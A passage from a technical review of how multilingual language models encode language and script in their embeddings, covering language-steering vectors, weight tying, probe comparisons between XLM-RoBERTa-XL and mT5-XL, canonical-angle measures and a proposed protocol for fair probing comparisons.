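Lopo and colleagues did something similar for language in *Language Surgery in Multilingual Large Language Models*. They first probed Qwen2.5-0.5B at three depths, using sentences in about 200 languages:

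| Layer | Similarity between translations | F1, linear probe | F1, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.591 | 94.21 | 83.69 |
| Middle | 0.922 | 91.76 | 55.32 |
| Last | 0.375 | 92.46 | 71.73 |

In the middle of the model, translations lie close together and language is much less prominent, but a linear probe can still read it almost as well as before. To intervene at this layer, Lopo and colleagues reduced the hidden states to the 100 dimensions that best separate the languages, averaged them for each language, and converted the averages back into full-sized vectors. They then subtracted the English vector from the hidden state and added the Indonesian one to move from English to Indonesian.

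Using the vectors raised the pass rate from 29.4% to 78.9% on a test of whether a model answers in the requested language. Five worked examples instead raised it to only 56.8%. In the version that Alibaba had further trained to follow instructions, the base model's vectors worked as well as that version's own (81.5% against 81.0%).

They also say the method preserves meaning, but the evidence is mixed. Human judges rated the naturalness of Indonesian answers to English prompts at 2.77 out of 5, above the 1.83 for ordinary Indonesian answers. Thai answers to English prompts scored 1.10, close to the minimum, though the model's ordinary Thai was also poor at 1.70. The automatic comparison with reference answers is hard to trust because Thai, Turkish and Japanese all score exactly 15.97.

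A change of language can also be mistaken for some other improvement. Punglia and colleagues weakened the language directions in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and strengthened them near the output. The best setting for accuracy raised correct answers to maths problems from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the language of the problem fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share of answers that were both correct and in the right language also fell.

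### From hidden states to the embedding layer

*Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models* (2023) reports the intervention closest to the original probes, using multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa. Pushing hidden states towards one language and away from another made words of the first language more likely and words of the second less likely, without changing the likelihood of words in other languages. So at least one model family whose embeddings reveal script also uses linear language directions in its hidden states.

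The model doesn't necessarily use the script direction in its embeddings. A text model receives only embedding rows, so any information it has about the script of its input must come through them. But the first layers could identify the script from each row individually, as a lookup table would, without using the direction that Hangul rows share. Steering a later layer has the same effect in either case, so it can't distinguish between them.

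Removing the direction from the input rows would test this, but only a large effect would be easy to interpret. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT can recover information removed in early layers. After they removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes of later layers scored only 6 to 13 points lower, as long as the word itself was visible in the input. Later layers could recover the script in a similar way, because an embedding without its script direction still differs from every other embedding, and the surrounding tokens provide further clues. The effect could therefore be small even if the model normally uses the direction.

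No later layer can make such repairs when the model scores tokens for output. With weight tying, the model uses the embedding matrix for this scoring, so a direction in that matrix affects the predictions directly, as multilingual BERT shows for language. If the model instead scores tokens with a separate matrix, steering experiments provide even less evidence about the input embeddings that a probe examines.

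## How can probe results be compared across model families?

The probes predicted script with 99% accuracy from XLM-RoBERTa-XL and 93% from mT5-XL. Facebook AI and Google built these models differently at almost every stage, and any of those differences could have caused the gap. The setup of the probes could also have widened or narrowed it.

### What else differs between the two models

Most of the entries in this table come from Goyal and colleagues and Xue and colleagues, who trained the models.

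| | XLM-RoBERTa-XL | mT5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers per embedding | 2,560 | 2,048 |
| Architecture | Encoder with 36 layers | Encoder and decoder with 24 layers each |
| Training task | Predict hidden tokens | Write out missing stretches, three tokens long on average |
| Training text | CC100, 167 billion tokens | mC4, 6.4 trillion tokens |
| Tokens processed in training | 0.5 trillion | 1 trillion |
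| Input and output matrices | Tied | Separate |

XLM-RoBERTa-XL went through its training text about three times, while mT5-XL went through less than a sixth of its own. Both models processed about a million tokens per training step and sampled each language in proportion to its amount of text raised to the power 0.3. A language with 1,000 times as much text as another therefore appeared only about eight times as often.

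The starting values of the embeddings are harder to compare. Hugging Face's *XLM-RoBERTa-XL* documentation gives a standard deviation of 0.02 for new weights, while its mT5 documentation lists only a multiplier of 1.0, which isn't a standard deviation. Both settings describe how Hugging Face's software would start a new model, and the original training runs may have started differently.

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a like-for-like comparison is difficult because so many settings differ. With only one model from each family, no probe can show which of those differences affects the results.

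### Checking which model ties its matrices

Weight tying, which shares parameters between the embedding and the output layer, directly changes what training does to an embedding. Hugging Face's documentation lists XLM-RoBERTa-XL as tied, and *Rethinking Embedding Coupling in Pre-trained Language Models* (Chung, Févry and colleagues, 2020) lists the base and large versions as tied too. The evidence for mT5 is less direct. Xue and colleagues based it on a recipe called T5.1.1, which the *Models* page of T5X, Google's software library for these models, describes as having no such sharing.

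Hugging Face's documentation for mT5 agrees, but Hugging Face gives the opposite default in another version. The published sizes settle the question, because a separate output matrix adds many parameters. For mT5 the check uses the smallest version, whose full dimensions are in the documentation:

| Model | Parameters in the layers | One token matrix | Total if tied | Total if separate | Published total |
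|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa-XL | 2.83 billion | 0.64 billion | 3.47 billion | 4.12 billion | 3.5 billion |
| mT5-Small | 44 million | 128 million | 172 million | 300 million | About 300 million |

XLM-RoBERTa-XL's parameter count adds up only if its input and output matrices are tied, and mT5-Small's only if they are separate. mT5's encoder and decoder must also share one input matrix, since a third matrix would bring the total to 428 million. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Tied weights for encoder and decoder vocab matrix hard coded in T5?*, a user noticed the same sharing in several related models.

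The conflicting defaults can cause probing errors. Hugging Face's *Fix T5 v1.1 detection*, a note on a software correction, reports that a change to the tying setting had stopped the library from recognizing T5.1.1 models properly. If software wrongly ties mT5's input and output matrices on loading, a researcher who means to probe the output matrix may probe the input matrix twice. The researcher can catch this with one line of code that checks whether the two matrices differ.

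### Why the comparison needs shared tokens

A probe's accuracy depends on which tokens a vocabulary contains. Suppose that in both models a Hangul probe gets 99% of whole words right but only 80% of short fragments. If fragments make up 10% of the Hangul tokens in one model and 40% in the other, the probe scores 97.1% on the first and 91.4% on the second. This 5.7-point gap comes entirely from the tokenizers, and it is almost as large as the real one.

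Testing both models on the same strings removes this problem. Wen-Yi and Mimno found a 59.4% overlap for non-Latin tokens, so such tests are possible in many scripts. Their text doesn't define how the percentage was calculated. If two vocabularies of equal size each share 59.4% of their tokens with the other, the shared tokens make up only 42% of the distinct tokens in the two combined.

Shared tokens have drawbacks too. They are probably more common than the rest, so both models may score higher on them than on their full vocabularies. A shared token can also occur in different contexts in the two models. If one tokenizer has a single token for "Sparrow" and the other splits it into "Spar" and "row", the token "row" occurs as part of that word only in the second model.

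Each added model shrinks the set of shared tokens. Adding BLOOM to XLM-RoBERTa and mT5 left Wen-Yi and Mimno with 45,000. *NusaAksara* (2025), a benchmark for Indonesian scripts, counts 1,346 Thai tokens in the vocabulary of Llama 3.1, so a Thai comparison that includes that model can use at most that many. In another vocabulary, of about 250,000 tokens, it counts 2,346 Telugu tokens but only 25 in Cherokee and one in Ogham, an early Irish script. Ten-fold cross-validation needs at least ten tokens in a category, and a useful score needs many more.

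### What weight tying does to an embedding matrix

Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, asked whether a tied embedding matrix is more like an untied model's input matrix or its output matrix. They compared tied and untied versions of the open model OLMo-1B. Because the columns of two separately trained matrices don't correspond, they first fitted a linear map from one matrix to the other, then measured the average cosine similarity between each token's two vectors. They did the same with GPT-Neo-2.7B, which is tied, and Pythia-2.8B, which is not.

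| Matrices compared | OLMo-1B | GPT-Neo and Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Untied output and tied | 0.719 | 0.637 |
| Untied input and tied | 0.525 | 0.507 |
| Untied input and untied output | 0.574 | 0.518 |

In both pairs of models, the tied matrix resembles the untied output matrix more than the untied input matrix. A fitted linear map produces some similarity even between random matrices, about √(d/n) for n tokens and d columns. For GPT-Neo and Pythia, that would be about 0.26 if the map was fitted on the 36,938 tokens they share, so all the similarity values are well above chance.

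Comparing nearest neighbours, which requires no fitted map, gives the same ranking. The tied OLMo matrix shares 73% of each token's ten nearest neighbours with the untied output matrix and 50% with the untied input matrix. Between Qwen3-4B (tied) and Qwen3-8B (untied), the overlap is 71% for the output matrix and 37% for the input matrix. Between GPT-Neo and Pythia, it is only slightly higher for the output matrix, at 41% compared with 37%.

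Output rows receive more training than input rows because every prediction changes all of them at least slightly. Lopardo and colleagues found that about 70% of the total gradient, the signal that adjusts the weights, came from the output side during the first 1,000 steps of training a tied OLMo-1B.

They also measured how far the rows of untied models had moved from their random starting values, again using cosine similarity. If what a row learns is at right angles to its random start, squaring the cosine gives the share of the row's squared length that still comes from the start:

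| Model and stage of training | Input rows: cosine | Share from start | Output rows: cosine | Share from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, step 20,000 | 0.87 | 76% | 0.56 | 31% |
| OLMo-7B, step 50,000 | 0.75 | 56% | 0.38 | 14% |
| Pythia-1B, end of training | 0.32 | 10% | 0.21 | 4% |

Input rows change slowly at first but have mostly left their starting values by the end.

To test the cause, Lopardo and colleagues multiplied the input-side gradients of a tied model by five. After 10,000 steps, the tied matrix's similarity to the untied input matrix had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the untied output matrix had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the expected direction but tiny, and each setting had only one training run. The two OLMo models were also trained on different versions of their dataset, so tying isn't the only difference between them.

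### Could weight tying explain mT5's lower score?

Training a model to predict Korean text moves the output rows of Hangul tokens in a common direction. In XLM-RoBERTa, the same rows serve as the input embeddings that a probe reads. mT5's input rows don't get this shift, so they may encode script less strongly and meaning more strongly. This could explain both the probe's lower accuracy on mT5 and why mT5's tokens have neighbours in many scripts.

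This hypothesis appears to be untested, and there are reasons to doubt it. Lopardo and colleagues studied only models that write text from left to right, and they didn't look at scripts. Multilingual BERT ties its input and output embeddings, yet some translations are close together in its embedding matrix. Random starting values are also unlikely to obscure the script of most mT5 tokens. They are spread evenly over all 2,048 directions, so very little of their effect lies along the script direction. They would matter mainly for tokens whose embeddings barely changed in training, and even a token that makes up a billionth of the text occurs about 1,000 times in a trillion tokens.

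The test is to probe mT5-XL's input and output matrices with the same tokens and folds, and to report accuracy separately for rare and common tokens.

| Cause of the lower score | Expected score for mT5's output matrix | Where the input matrix's errors should be |
|---|---|---|
| Input rows don't get the push from predictions | Close to XLM-RoBERTa's | Among common and rare tokens |
| Some input rows had too little training | Higher than the input matrix's | Mostly among rare tokens |
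| Training text, training task or tokenizer | About the same as the input matrix's | No clear prediction |

A high score for the output matrix would not be conclusive, because output rows might mark script more strongly in any model, regardless of the input rows. Models that differ only in tying would provide better evidence. Chung and colleagues trained such a pair, two versions of multilingual BERT with the same layers and training conditions. Untying raised the average score on multilingual tasks only slightly, from 62.3 to 62.7, but nobody seems to have probed the two models' embeddings for script.

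Chung and colleagues also built RemBERT, an encoder for 110 languages with separate input and output embeddings. Like XLM-RoBERTa, it has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens and is trained to predict masked tokens. If probes scored as low on its input embeddings as on mT5's, mT5's decoder and training task would be less likely explanations for mT5's low score. But RemBERT's input embeddings have only 256 dimensions, and their small width could also cause a low score.

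### Do different sizes of a model have the same neighbours?

A difference between families is more meaningful if models within each family give similar results. Wen-Yi and Mimno probed only the XL models, but they compared embeddings from models of several sizes in two other ways.

One way to compare models is neighbour overlap, the number of nearest neighbours that a token has in common in two models. This was measured for each of the 45,000 tokens shared with BLOOM, using the token's 100 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity in each model. Two random lists of 100 from the 45,000 tokens would share 0.2 tokens on average.

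| Models compared | Shared neighbours out of 100 |
|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa-XL and XXL | About 60 |
| Different sizes of mT5 | 20 to 30 |
| BLOOM with 3 billion parameters and other models | 15 to 20 |
| BLOOM with 1.1 billion parameters and other models | 5 to 10 |

Wen-Yi and Mimno conclude that embedding geometries are similar across model sizes. This conclusion fits XLM-RoBERTa much better than mT5, where at least 70 of a token's 100 nearest neighbours change with model size. mT5-XL may therefore not represent its family well. Probing the other mT5 sizes would show how much its 93% probe accuracy varies across the family.

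We would expect the low overlap in mT5 if its input rows kept more of their random starting values, which differ between training runs. But it could have other causes. For example, if a token has several hundred neighbours at nearly the same distance, small differences between models can change which 100 are closest.

### Canonical angles

The other measure compares whole matrices. Let A and B contain the embeddings of the same n tokens in two models, in the same order, with p and q columns. The calculation has three steps:

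1. Factor each matrix as A = Q_A R_A and B = Q_B R_B (the QR decomposition). The columns of Q_A are at right angles to each other, have length 1, and can be combined to give every column of A. Q_B does the same for B.
2. Multiply to get M = Q_AᵀQ_B, which contains the cosine between each column of Q_A and each column of Q_B.
3. Factor M as UΣVᵀ (the singular value decomposition, or SVD). The entries on the diagonal of Σ lie between 0 and 1 and are the cosines of the canonical angles.

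The largest cosine measures the closest match between a weighted sum of A's columns and a weighted sum of B's. Applying a rotation or any other invertible linear transformation to either matrix doesn't change it.

Canonical angles are relevant to probes because a probe's scores are a weighted sum of the embedding matrix's columns plus a constant. If all the cosines were 1, a probe trained without a penalty could do equally well on either matrix. The largest cosine measures only how closely the best-matching pair of weighted sums agrees, one from each matrix, and that pair may have nothing to do with script.

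Wen-Yi and Mimno report only the largest cosine, which is 0.99 between XLM-RoBERTa models and 0.95 to 0.97 between mT5 models. They take this as evidence of very similar geometry because comparisons with a random matrix gave 0.14 to 0.27.

A large average embedding can give two embedding matrices a high cosine similarity even when they have nothing else in common. Suppose two models each embed the same four tokens in a single column, A = (6, 4, 6, 4) and B = (6, 6, 4, 4). The cosine between the columns is 100/104, or 0.96. Subtracting the average, 5, from every entry leaves (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), whose cosine is 0. The 0.96 came only from the shared average, and the differences between tokens are uncorrelated across the two models.

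The same happens in wide matrices. Suppose that, measured along the direction of the average embedding, the average is k times as large as the standard deviation in both models. Even if the remaining variation is unrelated, the largest cosine is at least about

k² / (k² + 1)

This is 0.90 for k = 3, 0.96 for k = 5 and 0.99 for k = 10. Wen-Yi and Mimno don't mention subtracting the averages, so their values could reflect large average embeddings. Comparison with a random matrix whose entries are centred on zero can't reveal the problem, because that matrix has no large average. The neighbour overlap is better evidence that XLM-RoBERTa models are alike, although a large average can distort cosine similarities too.

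The random baseline also depends on the widths of the matrices. With α = p/n and β = q/n, the largest cosine between two unrelated random matrices is approximately

√(α(1 − β)) + √(β(1 − α))

as long as p + q is smaller than n. Wen-Yi and Mimno used a random matrix with 512 columns. Assuming 105,000 shared tokens, the formula gives:

| Columns in the two matrices | Largest cosine expected by chance |
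|---|---|
| 512 and 512 | 0.14 |
| 512 and 4,096 | 0.27 |
| 2,560 and 2,048 | 0.29 |
| 4,096 and 4,096 | 0.39 |

The first two rows match the ends of the published range for the baseline, so width alone could explain why it varies. The right baseline for the two XL models is a pair of random matrices of the same width. The measure is uninformative for a single small script such as Thai, because with 1,346 tokens and more than 2,000 columns in each matrix, the largest cosine is 1 whatever the matrices contain.

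A better version would subtract the column averages first and report all the cosines. The average of their squares has a chance level of only max(p, q)/n, or 2.4% for the XL models with 105,000 tokens.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

A fair comparison of two or more families could go as follows:

1. Decode the tokens, give all vocabularies the same space marker, and keep the strings that every model has. Drop matrix rows without a token. A user's note on Hugging Face's *xlm-roberta-xl* gives 250,880 rows but only 250,002 tokenizer entries for that model, which leaves 878 unused rows.
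2. Label each string once. Use the same negatives and the same ten folds for every model, with each word family in a single fold.
3. Centre and scale the columns and choose the penalty on the training folds, separately for each model.
4. Run the probes at full width and again at a common width.
5. Repeat them with smaller training sets.
6. Compare the models token by token, and report each category's errors separately for rare and common tokens.
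7. Include several sizes from each family, and both matrices of every untied model.

To give the embeddings a common width, a researcher could project XLM-RoBERTa-XL's 2,560 columns onto 2,048 random directions and average the probe results over several projections. Principal component analysis, the usual way to reduce dimensions, would make the comparison unfair because it keeps the directions with the most variance. If script accounts for much of the variance in XLM-RoBERTa's embeddings but little in mT5's, the method could discard script information from mT5 alone.

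The earlier model of noise along the script direction shows how much width and training size should matter. Suppose the script averages lie r standard deviations from the boundary and the noise is the same in all d directions. A simple probe that uses the difference between the two class averages, estimated from n training tokens, then has an accuracy of about

Φ(r² / √(r² + d/n))

With r = 2 and 1,080 training tokens, this is 94.3% for 2,560 columns and 95.0% for 2,048. Extra columns that contain only noise make the probe slightly worse, so greater width alone probably doesn't explain XLM-RoBERTa's lead.

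Training size matters more when scores are close to 100%. The same formula with 2,560 columns gives:

| Training tokens | Accuracy for r = 3 | Accuracy for r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.7% | 99.3% |
| 1,080 | 99.6% | 99.99% |

Probes on the two matrices score almost the same when trained on the full training set, but differ by more than five points when trained on 100 tokens. Description length, which sums the probe's loss across training sizes, captures this difference in one number.

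Comparing token by token helps most when two models make many of the same mistakes. Suppose two sizes of mT5 make 80 and 70 errors on the same 1,200 tokens, and both get 60 of those tokens wrong. Their error rates differ by 0.83 percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.99 points for this difference, but using only the 30 tokens that just one model gets wrong gives 0.46. For XLM-RoBERTa-XL and mT5-XL the gain would be small, because XLM-RoBERTa-XL makes so few errors. The token-by-token results would still show which strings mT5-XL gets wrong.

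### Newer model families

Nobody seems to have repeated the script probe on the embedding matrices of Llama, Qwen, Gemma or GPT-OSS. The closest work is Hiraoka and Inui's probes for letters and the program that identifies languages from Gemma 3's embeddings, but neither provides a script accuracy to compare with 99% and 93%.

As with GPT-2, researchers have to decode Llama 3's tokens before labelling them. *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks* (2025) examined how Llama 3.2 splits Arabic text and found a token for the letter س written as a Latin O with a stroke and a raised 3, which stand in for the letter's two bytes. The paper calls such tokens misaligned, but the model never receives the stand-ins, so they can't affect its performance. They would affect the labels, though, because without decoding, the majority rule would produce a tie between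 LATIN and N.

Some scripts may also have few usable tokens. Gurgurov and colleagues note that Llama 2 has single tokens for Devanagari characters, while Llama 3 splits Devanagari into byte-level pieces. A Devanagari probe would have to leave these pieces out.

Qwen3 would be the most useful family to test. According to Lopardo and colleagues, all its models use the same tokenizer, but only those with up to 4 billion parameters have tied input and output embeddings; those with 8 billion or more do not. If tying strengthens the marking of script, the input matrices should score lower from 8 billion parameters upwards, and the drop should be sudden rather than gradual with size. Researchers could also compare the 8-billion-parameter model's input and output matrices, which have the same tokens and width and come from the same training run.
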